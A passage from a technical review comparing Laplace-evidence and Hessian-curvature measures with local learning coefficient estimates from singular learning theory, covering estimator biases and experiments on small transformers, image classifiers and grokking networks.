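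*Walking on the Fiber* (2025) notes that the Hessian of an over-parameterised network is often not positive definite, and warns that regularising it can bias the Laplace approximation. It proposes exploring the posterior's curved shape directly instead of fitting one Gaussian.

### A case where the repair is exact

The damped determinant is exact when the loss is quadratic everywhere, even if many parameters are redundant. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) tested this on linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. The model has d parameters, but only r combinations of them affect its predictions. The model's exact evidence contains a damped log-determinant of the form above, and λ = r/2.

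Rao fixed d at 6, varied r and measured how the error of the BIC estimate of the log evidence changed with log n. The slope should be −(d − r)/2, because BIC charges for d parameters when only r matter. The measured slopes were −2.50 for r = 1, −1.49 for r = 3 and 0.07 for r = 6. Using r/2 as the coefficient brought every slope to within 0.07 of zero. (The paper's proposition gives the error the opposite sign, but its tables agree with the argument here.)

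In another experiment, Rao described the same three-dimensional subspace with three columns and then with six. The exact log evidence hardly changed, from −297.53 to −297.76, but the BIC estimate fell by about 8, from −293.80 to −301.75, because BIC penalized the three redundant columns. These results confirm the coefficient r/2 for redundant linear models. They can't reveal errors from quartic directions, because a linear model with squared error has no such directions.

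Changing a weight's units matters less here than for the trace, because α must change by the same factor as the curvature to describe the same prior, which leaves h_i/α unchanged. But moving along a curve of equivalent networks under a fixed prior does change the penalty. In the two-parameter network from the discussion of the trace, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) adds about 2 to the penalty when n is large, and this increase does not grow with n.

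The Laplace evidence still depends somewhat on the parameterisation under nonlinear changes. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) lists this dependence as a problem for Laplace approximations in neural networks, along with severe underfitting and a Hessian that is not definite in practice.

### Smith and Le on degeneracy

The best-known defence of Laplace evidence in deep learning is Smith and Le's (2017) *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. To explain why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise well on real ones, they argue that the evidence penalises sharp minima and does not depend on the parameterisation. They concede in a footnote that the Laplace approximation to the evidence can depend on the parameterisation.

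Their formula sums ½ log(λ_i/α) over the curvatures λ_i of the total cost, where α is the prior precision. The total cost includes the prior, so at a minimum λ_i = n h_i + α and the formula is the damped log-determinant. For points away from a minimum, they propose including only the curvatures at or above α. The sum is meant to describe the fraction of the prior's volume that fits the data, and this fraction can't exceed one.

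Smith and Le note that the Hessian of a large network is too big to compute and that permuting hidden units gives many equivalent minima. They argue that these difficulties are "not a major limitation" because the intuition from simple cases is enough to explain the results that interested them.

Their quantitative test fitted a logistic regression with 784 weights and a bias to 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. They compared its evidence with that of a null model that gives both classes equal probability, so its total cross-entropy is 800 log 2, or about 555. With random labels, the null model had higher evidence at every strength of regularisation. With the true labels, the logistic model had higher evidence over a range of strengths, and its evidence peaked at the strength with the lowest test cross-entropy.

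Lau and colleagues reply that Smith and Le are only partly right. They say the expansion with d/2 and log det H holds for a very benign kind of degeneracy, but in general the free energy expansion needs λ instead of d/2, and log det H is ill-defined for neural networks. They also cite earlier researchers who used the same expansion to study the competition between loss and the width of minima, and who concluded that singular Hessians call for a more refined measure.

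The permutations that Smith and Le name are indeed benign. A hidden layer with 800 distinct units has 800! equivalent arrangements, each with a separate minimum. Adding up their contributions raises the log evidence by log 800!, or about 4,550. This increase does not depend on n, and it is the same for any two solutions whose 800 units are all distinct.

Continuous degeneracy changes the coefficient of log n. At a minimally singular minimum, integrating the Gaussian over only the curved directions, as we did for the line w₁ = 1, gives the correct coefficient. This method fails for quartic directions and crossing surfaces, because a Gaussian does not describe how the loss confines the parameters there.

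Smith and Le did not test those cases. Their experiment used regularised logistic regression, which has a single minimum with a positive-definite total Hessian, the setting the Laplace approximation was designed for. They did not compute the evidence for deep networks, relying instead on others' finding that the largest curvature increases when a network trains on random labels. Their batch-size results, in which the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate and training set size, concern the noise in gradient descent and would not reveal an error in the coefficient of log n. Lau and colleagues are right about the expansion, but this does not undermine Smith and Le's explanation of their linear experiments.

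### Scaling the evidence to deep networks

In 1992, when neural networks were small enough for exact Hessians, MacKay proposed choosing between them by their Laplace evidence. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to image classifiers. It replaces the Hessian with a Gauss–Newton or empirical Fisher matrix, simplifies that matrix to a Kronecker-factored or diagonal form, and adds a separate prior precision for each layer. The resulting matrix is positive definite, so its log-determinant is always finite.

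Their method also adjusts the prior precisions during training. Every few epochs, it computes the determinant over the whole training set and changes the precisions to raise the estimated evidence. This roughly doubled the training time on a convolutional network, but the method needs no validation data to choose the strength of regularisation.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, the Kronecker-factored version raised a convolutional network's test accuracy from 77.4% with cross-validation to 80.5%, and a residual network's from 83.7% to 86.1%. Immer and colleagues report that their method matched or beat cross-validated Bayesian predictions on six of eight small regression datasets.

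They also ranked about 40 trained networks of different widths and depths on each of several image datasets by their evidence, estimated with the diagonal empirical Fisher matrix. The rank correlation between estimated evidence and test accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 69% on Fashion-MNIST. Immer and colleagues suggest that the correlation is lower on Fashion-MNIST because the evidence was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

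These correlations are for the whole evidence, which includes how well each network fits the training data. Fit alone can separate a tiny network from a large one, so a high correlation does not show that the determinant measures complexity correctly. Immer and colleagues did not compare the determinant with λ or an LLC estimate.

The log evidence itself also varies with the approximation. For the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the log evidence per training image was −0.967 with the Kronecker-factored matrix and −1.359 with the diagonal one, a difference of almost 20,000 over 50,000 images. Part of this difference may reflect real differences between the networks, since each approximation guided its own training runs. The residual network still ranked above the convolutional one under both approximations.

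### Evidence and generalisation

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, raise an objection that would apply even if the evidence were computed exactly. The evidence is the probability that a model with parameters drawn from the prior would generate the training data, but someone choosing between trained networks wants to know how well each will predict new data. A model with a very broad prior may have low evidence and still predict new data well, because a few examples can be enough to rule out its bad parameters.

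In the damped formula, making the prior 100 times as wide divides α by 10,000, which adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the penalty for every well-determined direction. With 10,000 such directions, the log evidence falls by about 46,000, although the trained network's predictions may hardly change. The learning coefficient stays the same as long as the prior density is positive around the minimum.

Lotfi and colleagues find that evidence can be negatively correlated with the test performance of trained architectures, and they conclude that Laplace evidence is not well suited to architecture search or to learning hyperparameters in modern deep learning. Immer and colleagues, by contrast, report a 97% correlation. Both results can be true of the networks each group compared, so a high correlation on one set of architectures does not establish a general property of Laplace evidence.

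Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, the probability of the later part of the training data given the earlier part. In free-energy terms, this is roughly F_n − F_k, where k is the number of examples in the earlier part. Constants that depend on the prior largely cancel, and the complexity term becomes λ log(n/k). For n = 50,000 and k = 40,000, that term falls from 10.8λ to 0.22λ. Conditioning therefore makes the measure more relevant to prediction but less sensitive to λ.

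Lotfi and colleagues do defend using the evidence to compare fixed hypotheses and to learn constraints. For example, the evidence can recover the true dimension of a linear subspace from noisy data, whereas maximum likelihood always picks the largest dimension available.

### Singular BIC and sampled alternatives

If λ is available, one can put it into BIC in place of d/2. The obstacle is that λ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown when we are choosing a model. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, give a formula for mixtures of Poisson distributions that makes the problem concrete. If the model has H components and the truth has t, then

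λ = (3t + H − 2)/4.

A two-component model has three parameters, so d = 3. Its λ is d/2 = 3/2 if the data come from two components, but only 3/4 if they come from one.

Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer published the singular BIC in 2017 to deal with this circularity. It applies to an ordered family of models in which smaller models are special cases of larger ones. For each model, the method approximates the evidence under every candidate truth, using the learning coefficient that would apply if that candidate were correct. It then averages these values, weighting each candidate in proportion to its own singular BIC evidence. Since the weights depend on the results, the method solves for each model's evidence in order, starting with the smallest model.

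Suppose we are choosing between one and two Poisson components with 1,000 samples and equal prior probabilities. BIC selects two components only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than 6.9. If we knew that the true distribution had one component, the difference in penalties would be (3/4 − 1/2) log n, or 1.7. The singular BIC's threshold is 2.4, so it selects a second component on weaker evidence than BIC needs. Its threshold is above 1.7 because it includes some penalty for the possibility that both components are real.

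Choosing the number of components is a typical case where BIC penalizes the larger model too heavily, because the smaller model lies at singular points of the larger one. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) cites Drton and Plummer, who warn that a wrong expansion of the evidence can lead to wrong model choices, and computes coefficients for two-parameter models. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) studies the coefficients for models that explain correlated measurements through k hidden factors. These models form an ordered family, as the singular BIC requires. No comparable table of coefficients exists for modern neural networks.

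Sampling can estimate the free energy without such a table. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is n times the average loss from the LLC estimator, computed without the localisation penalty. It matches the free energy in the terms nL_n and λ log n. Takio and Suzuki estimate λ by subtracting n times the training loss of the Bayesian average prediction from WBIC and dividing by log n. In their tests on a normal distribution and a Poisson mixture, their estimator had lower bias and variance than two earlier ones based on WBIC. All these methods need posterior samples, so they lose the compute savings of a curvature measure.

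### When to use Laplace evidence

Laplace evidence is safest for regular models with many more samples than parameters, such as an ordinary regression with distinct inputs. It is also safe for linear models with redundant parameters, provided the determinant includes the prior precision and the penalty is not based on all d parameters, as it is in BIC.

For neural networks, the best-supported use of the Laplace evidence is to set the strength of regularisation within one architecture when no validation data are available. Immer and colleagues' results support this use, but Lotfi and colleagues' criticism is a good reason to check the choice on any held-out data that exist. Ranking architectures is riskier, because the prior and the matrix approximation can each shift the result by thousands. For choosing the number of mixture components or factors, the singular BIC is better if the coefficients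 are available, and WBIC is better otherwise.

The evidence itself is a poor way to estimate λ because it also depends on the fit, the prior and the sizes of the curvatures. Measuring how much the damped penalty grows from sample size n₁ to n₂, with the curvatures and α held fixed, removes most of these influences. At a minimally singular minimum, this growth approaches λ log(n₂/n₁) when both sample sizes are large enough for every non-zero curvature to count. At other minima, it can approach a smaller value.

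## When the sampled estimate is itself a function of the curvatures

The damped Laplace penalty grows at a rate of half the effective number of parameters. The LLC estimate is the same kind of count whenever the loss is quadratic over the region the sampler explores. The Hessian then determines the estimate completely, and sampling adds only error. Whether the loss is quadratic there depends on the network, the localisation strength γ, the inverse temperature β and the number of samples n.

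### The estimate for a quadratic loss

Suppose w* is a minimum of the training loss, and the excess loss around it is exactly ½ Σ h_i v_i². The sampler's density is then proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (nβh_i + γ) v_i²),

so the displacements v_i are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). Direction i raises the average loss by ½h_i/(nβh_i + γ). Adding up the directions and multiplying by nβ gives

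LLC estimate = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

Dividing the numerator and denominator of each term by nβ turns it into h_i/(h_i + c), with c = γ/(nβ). The estimate is therefore exactly half of MacKay's N_eff with c as the threshold. A curvature far above c adds about ½ to the estimate, one equal to c adds ¼, and one far below c adds almost nothing.

The ½ for each well-constrained direction follows from the equipartition theorem of physics. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) explains it with a spring, whose average thermal energy does not depend on its stiffness. The localisation penalty is like a second spring attached to every direction. Its energy does not count towards the loss, so a direction held mainly by the penalty adds less than ½.

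The formula makes precise the two limits from the discussion of the trace. As γ goes to zero, the contribution of each positive curvature tends to ½, so the estimate tends to r/2. When γ is much larger than nβ times the largest curvature, each curvature h_i contributes about nβh_i/(2γ), so the estimate is about nβTr(H)/(2γ).

Take n = 10,000, so that nβ is about 1,086, and three curvatures of 10, 0.1 and 0.001. Half the rank is 1.5.

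| γ | LLC estimate, ½N_eff | Trace formula, nβTr(H)/(2γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.495 | 548,000 |
| 1 | 1.256 | 5,480 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 548 |
| 100 | 0.761 | 54.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.266 | 0.548 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |

At γ = 100 the threshold c is 0.092, so the estimate counts the first curvature almost fully, about half of the second and hardly any of the third. At γ = 1 the threshold falls to 0.00092, and the estimate counts half of the third curvature. The trace formula becomes accurate only when γ is well above 10,000, because the penalty has to outweigh the curvature even in the steepest direction.

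An LLC estimate is therefore incomplete without its γ. Lau and colleagues note that their estimator depends on γ but omit it from the symbol, while *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) writes it as a subscript. Comparing γ values between papers also takes care. Furman and Lau print the penalty without the factor ½, which would make their γ = 1 equal to γ = 2 here, but their update rule has the usual form.

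### Higher-order terms show only if the sampler reaches them

For the loss w⁴, the trace, the rank and N_eff are all zero, although λ is 1/4. Numerical integration against the sampler's density, again with nβ = 1,086, gives LLC estimates of 0.247 at γ = 1, 0.226 at γ = 10, 0.099 at γ = 100 and 0.003 at γ = 1,000.

The quartic loss alone would let w spread to about (nβ)^(−1/4), or 0.17. At γ = 1 the penalty allows much larger movements, so the loss sets the limit and the estimate is close to λ. At γ = 1,000 the penalty keeps w within about 0.03 of zero, where w⁴ is around one millionth. Even multiplied by nβ = 1,086, this rise in loss adds almost nothing to the estimate. The sampled estimate and the Hessian then both wrongly indicate that the direction is flat.

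A strong penalty does not always hide higher-order terms, because small movements in many weights can add up. Consider the loss a²‖b‖², where a is one weight and b contains 1,000 others, all zero at the minimum. Such terms appear at redundant hidden units, as in the reduced-rank network discussed earlier. The Hessian at the minimum is zero and λ is 1/2. At γ = 1,000 each entry of b moves by only about 0.03, but the 1,000 squared movements add up to about 1. The loss during sampling is therefore roughly a², with a curvature of 2 along a, and the estimate is about 0.34.

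If most of a network's d parameters are nearly unconstrained, the sampled points lie about √(d/γ) from w*. With a million parameters and γ = 100, that distance is about 100, although each weight typically moves by only 0.1. Small movements in individual weights therefore do not show that the quadratic approximation holds.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows how far samplers can move from a checkpoint. In small ReLU networks trained on MNIST, Cai set the width of the penalty, γ^(−1/2), to the root-mean-square size of a weight. At the checkpoints where Cai checked it, the root-mean-square movement per weight stayed within about 1% of this width, so the samples lay about as far from the checkpoint as the checkpoint lay from zero. The loss constrained too few directions to change the overall distance noticeably. There is little reason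 to expect a quadratic expansion at the checkpoint to hold that far away.

### A second estimate from the variance

The same samples give another estimate of λ. Instead of the average excess loss, it uses how much the loss varies from sample to sample:

variance estimate = (nβ)² Var[L_n(w)].

For a quadratic loss, the variance of ½h_iv_i² is ½h_i² times the squared variance of v_i. The directions are independent, so their contributions add up to

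variance estimate = ½ Σ (nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ))².

The variance estimate squares each fraction, so a half-counted direction adds 1/8 instead of 1/4. At a quadratic minimum, the variance estimate can therefore never exceed the mean estimate. In the three-direction example, it is 0.626 at γ = 100 and 1.126 at γ = 1, compared with mean estimates of 0.761 and 1.256.

Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposed the variance estimate and proved that, without a localisation penalty and under standard assumptions, it converges to λ as the sample size grows. Imai tested it on a mixture of two normal distributions with data drawn from a single normal distribution, for which λ is 3/4. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the average estimate fell from 0.835 with 50 samples to 0.764 with 1,000. The spread between datasets was about 0.14 at both sizes, because it shrinks only at the rate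 1/√(log n). The estimate from one dataset may therefore be far from λ even with perfect sampling.

Physicists call a similar quantity heat capacity. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, define a "learning capacity" in this way for Bayesian models. For a Gaussian model with K unknown means, N samples and a prior worth N₀ samples, it is ½K/(1 + N₀/N)². This is the variance formula above with K equal curvatures and N₀/N in place of γ/(nβh). When data are scarce, the parameters "freeze out", meaning that the prior fixes them and they contribute little to the learning capacity.

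The learning capacity also falls near singular points. For a mixture of two exponential distributions with 100 observations, LaMont and Wiggins computed a learning capacity of 1.5 when both components were present, which is half the number of free parameters (three). When one component had zero weight, the learning capacity was 0.61.

### What the gap between the two estimates reveals

Write M for the mean estimate and V for the variance estimate. For a quadratic loss,

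M − V = ½ Σ s_i(1 − s_i), where s_i = nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

A direction adds nothing to the gap when the estimate counts it fully or not at all. It adds the most, 1/8, when its curvature equals the threshold. A large gap therefore means many curvatures lie near the threshold, so changing γ or nβ will change the estimate.

A more general version of this holds for any loss measured from a fixed reference. As nβ increases, the average loss falls at a rate equal to its variance. Differentiating M = nβ E[L_n(w) − L_n(w*)] with γ held fixed then gives

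dM/d log(nβ) = M − V.

The gap equals the slope of the estimate against the logarithm of nβ. At γ = 1 in the three-direction example, the gap is 0.129, so a 10% increase in nβ should raise the estimate by about 0.012. We can get this slope from a single run instead of sampling at several temperatures.

However, a small gap does not mean that the estimate is close to λ. In the three-direction example, the gap is smaller at γ = 10 than at γ = 1 (0.083 compared with 0.129), although the estimate is further from r/2. At γ = 10 the smallest curvature adds little to either estimate. The gap is more misleading for the loss 0.0001w² + w⁴ from the Laplace comparison. The true λ is 1/2, but at γ = 1 and nβ = 1,086, M is 0.248 and the gap is below 0.002, so the estimate looks settled. Half of N_eff is 0.089, which matches neither M nor λ.

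Logarithmic corrections can also make the gap misleadingly small. For u²v², which has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 2, Cai calculated a mean estimate of 0.4296 and a variance estimate of 0.4246 at nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25. The estimates differ by only 0.005, yet both are about 0.07 too low. They approach 1/2 so slowly that increasing nβ tenfold barely reduces the error.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tries to remove this kind of bias by estimating at several temperatures, plotting the estimates against 1/log(nβ) and extending the line to zero. It recommends raising nβ before adding a localisation penalty, because the penalty stabilises the runs but changes what they measure.

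The quadratic formula supports this advice and shows why one should not extrapolate this way while a penalty still distorts the estimates. With γ = 1, the three-direction example gives 1.256 at nβ = 1,086 and 1.457 at ten times that value. Extrapolating linearly in 1/log(nβ) from these two points gives 2.07, well above the correct 1.5, because the penalty's effect on a quadratic direction eventually shrinks much faster, like 1/(nβ).

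### Checkpoints on a slope

The derivation so far assumes that w* is a minimum. At a mid-training checkpoint, the loss usually still has a slope, which affects the two estimates in opposite ways.

Take a loss with gradient g and no curvature at all, L_n(w* + v) = L_n(w*) + g·v. The sampler's density is then a Gaussian centred at −nβg/γ, downhill from the checkpoint, with variance 1/γ in every direction. The average loss at the sampled points is lower than at the checkpoint by nβ‖g‖²/γ, and the loss has variance ‖g‖²/γ. Multiplying by nβ and (nβ)² respectively gives

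mean estimate = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, variance estimate = +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With nβ = 1,086 and γ = 100, a gradient of length 0.01 along a direction with zero curvature changes the mean estimate by −1.18 and the variance estimate by +1.18. Both changes are larger in magnitude than the 0.76 that the three curvatures contributed at the same γ. Positive curvature along the gradient reduces the effect. With a curvature of 0.1 in that direction, the mean estimate changes by −0.42 and the variance estimate by +0.13.

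Negative curvatures also make the mean and variance estimates differ. With the same settings, a curvature of −0.05 lowers the mean estimate by 0.59 and raises the variance estimate by 0.71. Once nβ|h| reaches γ, the penalty is too weak to confine the sampler under the quadratic approximation, and the formula no longer applies. The result for a real loss then depends on how the loss behaves farther from the point where the curvature is measured.

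These effects were large in Cai's networks. With nβ = 10,000, the estimate averaged about −3,160 after one epoch and became positive only between epochs 8 and 9. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* notes that the estimate is positive at a local minimum of the training loss, provided no sampled point has a lower loss. A negative estimate therefore shows that the sampler found lower losses nearby, and we should not read it as low complexity. A positive estimate can still include a negative contribution from the slope.

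The variance estimate needs no reference loss, because subtracting a constant from every loss leaves the variance unchanged. However, the slope adds to the variance, and this can look like extra complexity.

### Noise, step size and short chains

Measuring the loss on a batch of data adds noise, which averages out of the mean estimate but makes each run less precise. In the variance estimate, the noise adds its own variance, multiplied by (nβ)².

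Cai measured this noise by evaluating each sampled network on many separate batches. For the same parameters, the loss can differ between batches only because of the data, so Cai used these differences to estimate the noise and subtract its contribution. At epoch 40, the raw variance estimate averaged 801 across five training runs, and noise accounted for 77.5% of it, leaving about 180. Averaging each loss over 512 batches of 64 images had reduced its noise to about 0.0025, but multiplying by 10,000 and squaring turns that into roughly 620.

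Between epochs 40 and 100, the raw estimate fell in all five runs, while the corrected estimate rose in all five. The correction needs evaluation batches that are independent of those driving the sampler, so the sampling batches can't be reused to save computation, as they usually are.

Even the corrected estimate depended heavily on the width of the penalty. At epoch 40 it was 65, 180, 463 and 840 for widths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the root-mean-square weight, so there was no plateau to identify with λ. The late rise was more robust, appearing in 19 of 20 combinations of training run and width, but it remained in only 3 of 20 after Cai subtracted a linear trend from the sampled losses. The slope may therefore contribute to the rise, which Cai does not interpret as a change in curvature or in λ. These results come from a single network design on one dataset, and Cai warns against applying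 the 77.5% figure to other settings.

Finite step sizes bring the sharpness of the loss back into the estimate. Suppose each step multiplies the gradient of the log density by η. In a quadratic direction, the sampled variance is then too large by a factor of

1/(1 − ½η(nβh + γ)).

For the loss w² with ηnβ = 0.05, Cai gives a mean estimate of 0.526 and a variance estimate of 0.554, when both should be 0.5. The overestimate grows with the curvature, so the steepest directions can each contribute more than ½. Small steps avoid this but slow the sampler along flat directions.

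In the three-direction example with γ = 1, a step size that inflates the steepest direction by 11% leaves the flattest one needing about 26,000 steps to reach the correct variance. After 3,000 steps from w*, its variance is only about a fifth of that value, and it contributes 0.05 instead of 0.26. A short chain therefore acts like a stronger localisation penalty. The output may look stable because the steep directions settle quickly, even though the flat ones still contribute far too little.

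### What agreement with the Hessian means

The quadratic formula gives some support for replacing sampling with curvature. If half of N_eff matches the LLC estimate at every checkpoint, the curvatures contain any information about training that the estimate does. They may be more useful, since one spectrum gives N_eff for every threshold, whereas the sampler needs a new run for each γ. N_eff also leaves out curvatures too small to resolve, as Bushnaq suggests doing for the rank.

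The same formula weakens any inference from this agreement to λ. Muta and Imaizumi point out that N_eff never exceeds the Hessian rank, and their lower bound on λ then gives

½N_eff ≤ r/2 ≤ λ.

At a minimum of the loss, λ can therefore be much larger than the LLC estimate even when the estimate agrees with half of N_eff. For example, a loss with 100 separate quartic directions has λ = 25. At γ = 1,000 and nβ = 1,086, the LLC estimate is about 0.3 and half of N_eff is zero, so the two are close to each other but far below λ.

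Tests on models with known coefficients only partly settle whether samplers detect quartic terms. For deep linear networks, Furman and Lau used the smallest λ among all the global minima as the theoretical value, but they sampled around one randomly generated minimum. They expected λ at that minimum to be close to the theoretical value but were not certain. When all the weight matrices have full rank, λ equals half the Hessian rank, so a matching estimate shows that the sampler counts the curved directions correctly but does not test its response to quartic terms.

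Agreement between the Hessian-based value and the sampled LLC estimate is good evidence that the Hessian can replace sampling for that network at that γ and nβ, but weak evidence about λ. A strong penalty or a short chain can produce the agreement by keeping the sampler out of regions where the terms that the Hessian omits matter. The evidence about λ is stronger if the estimate stays the same as γ decreases and the chains get longer, though a stable estimate can still be half the true value, as with the loss 0.0001w² + w⁴.

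## Side-by-side measurements in trained networks

Few researchers have measured both a curvature proxy and the LLC on the same trained network. Most who did used the trace as the proxy, and nearly all worked with small models. In these comparisons, the trace tracks the LLC estimate for part of training and then diverges from it.

### A regression transformer

Hoogland and colleagues made the comparison on their transformer with about 50,000 parameters, which learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each input is a series of pairs (x, y) generated from a hidden vector with added noise, and the network is trained to predict the next y with squared-error loss. Plateaus in the LLC curve divided training into five stages. The network first learned the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs, then learned to use them, and later specialised to the distribution of its training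 tasks.

They estimated the LLC by sampling from a dataset of about a million examples, and computed the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues on 1,024 examples with the PyHessian library. All three measures rose in the first part of the second stage. At about step 20,000, the Hessian measures began to fall while the LLC kept rising. All three fell in the first part of the third stage, until the Hessian measures began to rise at about step 120,000.

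The Hessian measures showed only one of the four boundaries between stages. The loss curve, which every training run records, clearly showed two, so it was more useful than the Hessian measures for finding stage boundaries.

The test favours the LLC because plateaus in the LLC curve define the stage boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve and look for points where its slope against the logarithm of training time is close to zero. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for "close to zero". They also reset the random seed before each estimate, which makes the curve smoother by giving every checkpoint the same batches and noise. Noise can hide a turning point, as Cai found for the variance estimate. Still, most of the stages match changes in the network's behaviour, and the same five stages appeared in five training runs, although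 the Hessian comparison covers one run.

Hoogland and colleagues argue that the disagreement arises because the largest curvatures dominate the trace and hide the finer changes in degeneracy that dominate the LLC. The quadratic formula for the LLC estimate shows how this could happen. Their sampler weights the gradient of the loss and the pull back towards the checkpoint equally, so the threshold c = γ/(nβ) is 1. Suppose a network has 10 large curvatures that shrink and 200 small ones that grow.

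| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 large curvatures | 1,000 each | 800 each |
| 200 small curvatures | 0.5 each | 2 each |
| Trace | 10,100 | 8,400 |
| Half the rank | 105 | 105 |
| Half of N_eff, c = 1 | 38.3 | 71.7 |

The trace falls by 17% and the exact rank does not change, but the estimate nearly doubles because the small curvatures have crossed the threshold.

Hoogland and colleagues did not compare the LLC with the rank, N_eff or a full spectrum, so their experiment does not test this explanation. If the explanation is right, the Hessian contains information about the LLC that the trace loses, and N_eff with a threshold near 1 should follow the LLC estimate. If the sampler instead reached places where quartic terms matter, N_eff would also fail to follow it. The slope of the loss at mid-training checkpoints, which lowers the LLC estimate, could also have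 contributed. Granziol's account of a falling trace does not apply, because it concerns classifiers that grow more confident and this network predicts numbers.

### Two optimisers on image data

Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with natural gradient descent (NGD) for training small image classifiers. They trained fully connected networks of several sizes and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). SGD moves the parameters straight down the gradient. NGD first multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which lengthens the step in flat directions and shortens it in steep ones. Saghir and colleagues expected the longer steps to move the network out of highly degenerate regions and give it a higher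 λ.

NGD gave higher LLC estimates than the other optimiser in networks with one or two hidden layers, over a range of widths. It also gave a higher trace from epoch to epoch, so both measures ranked the two optimisers the same way.

This is weak evidence that the trace can rank models in general. With only two optimisers, a measure unrelated to λ would agree with it on the order half the time. NGD and SGD may also produce weights of different sizes or reach different losses after the same number of epochs, and either difference can change the trace without changing λ.

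Saghir and colleagues ran two further experiments that could have tested the trace harder, but they reported the LLC estimate and not the trace, so it is unknown whether the trace would have changed in the same way. In practice, NGD inverts the Fisher matrix plus a multiple of the identity, and a larger multiple makes NGD behave more like SGD. In the first experiment, raising either of the two constants that set this multiple lowered the LLC estimate. In the second, they trained a network with SGD until the LLC estimate had settled, then continued from the same point with each optimiser. The estimate often rose under NGD, while under SGD it stayed level or rose more slowly. Raising SGD's learning rate a hundredfold at that point made the loss drop sharply but did not raise the estimate.

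Over the epochs of a single run, the LLC estimate levelled off for both optimisers while the trace kept falling. This means the sampler's localisation penalty was not very strong, because a very strong penalty would have made the estimate proportional to the trace, and the two would have fallen together.

The count can stay steady while the curvatures fall, as long as they remain well above the threshold. If 1,000 curvatures drop from 10 to 5 and c is 0.1, the trace halves, but half of N_eff only falls from 495 to 490. Growing confidence, as in Granziol's account, would shrink the curvatures uniformly like this in a classifier that already fits its training images. Measuring the size of the network's outputs at each epoch would show whether this happened.

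### Modular addition and grokking

The trace did better in an experiment on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but predicts new ones well only much later. The network in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* learned addition modulo 53. It had 162,816 weights and one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input. Training used 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers, and the published curves average over 100 random seeds.

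Each LLC estimate used three chains, each with 100 discarded steps and 600 draws, for a total of 2,100 steps. Each trace estimate used 100 random probes. At equal batch sizes, and counting a Hessian-vector product as two to three gradients, the trace estimate took about a seventh to a tenth as much compute as the LLC estimate.

Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, so it didn't reflect the later change. The trace and the LLC estimate, both computed from training data alone, rose to a peak before the network began to generalise, then fell as validation accuracy rose. The trace could therefore have been used if the only goal was to anticipate the transition. After training and validation accuracy had both levelled off, the LLC estimate kept falling until it reached a plateau, but the trace began to rise.

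The paper attributes this late split to weight decay. In its interpretation, continued training simplifies the network's internal representation while making the loss steeper along the directions the network still uses.

A small calculation shows that weight decay can make a network sharper without changing its function. The units compute ba²x² as before, the inputs are ±1, the target coefficient is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Two identical units can each contribute half of the coefficient, or one unit can contribute all of it while the other's weights are zero. The table gives the arrangement with the smallest weights in each case.

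| | Two equal units | One active unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| Trace | 3.78 | 4.76 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Weight decay favours the single unit, whose trace is 26% higher. This explains how the trace can rise at constant λ, but not why the LLC estimate fell. Confirming the paper's interpretation would require the Hessian spectrum, or a count of the active units, at several late checkpoints.

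The experiment provides little information about absolute values. The paper treats its LLC estimates as meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the estimator, and it tests its theory by checking that the final estimate grows linearly with the network's width and with the modulus.

Its formula for a typical late solution also gives λ = 80,896 at this width, which is too high for this task. The 2,809 possible inputs have 53 outputs each, which puts at most 148,877 conditions on the weights, so λ cannot exceed half that number, or about 74,400. The formula counts every change in the network's quadratic function, including changes that don't affect the output for any possible input pair.

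The comparison with the trace covers one modulus, one width and one set of training settings. Further plots vary the modulus, width, learning rate and weight decay, but they show the LLC without the trace.

### A small language model and its attention heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) compares the LLC with more curvature measures than any other study. It includes the Hessian trace, the Fisher trace and an approximate Hessian rank, all measured in the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had identified five stages of training.

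The Hessian trace, estimated with 50 random probes on 100 samples of text, showed the boundary between the first and second stages, where the model moves from pairs of word fragments to longer sequences. It also showed the boundary between the third and fourth stages, when the induction heads begin to form, but not the one between the second and third. After the fourth stage, the LLC mostly stopped rising, while the trace kept rising.

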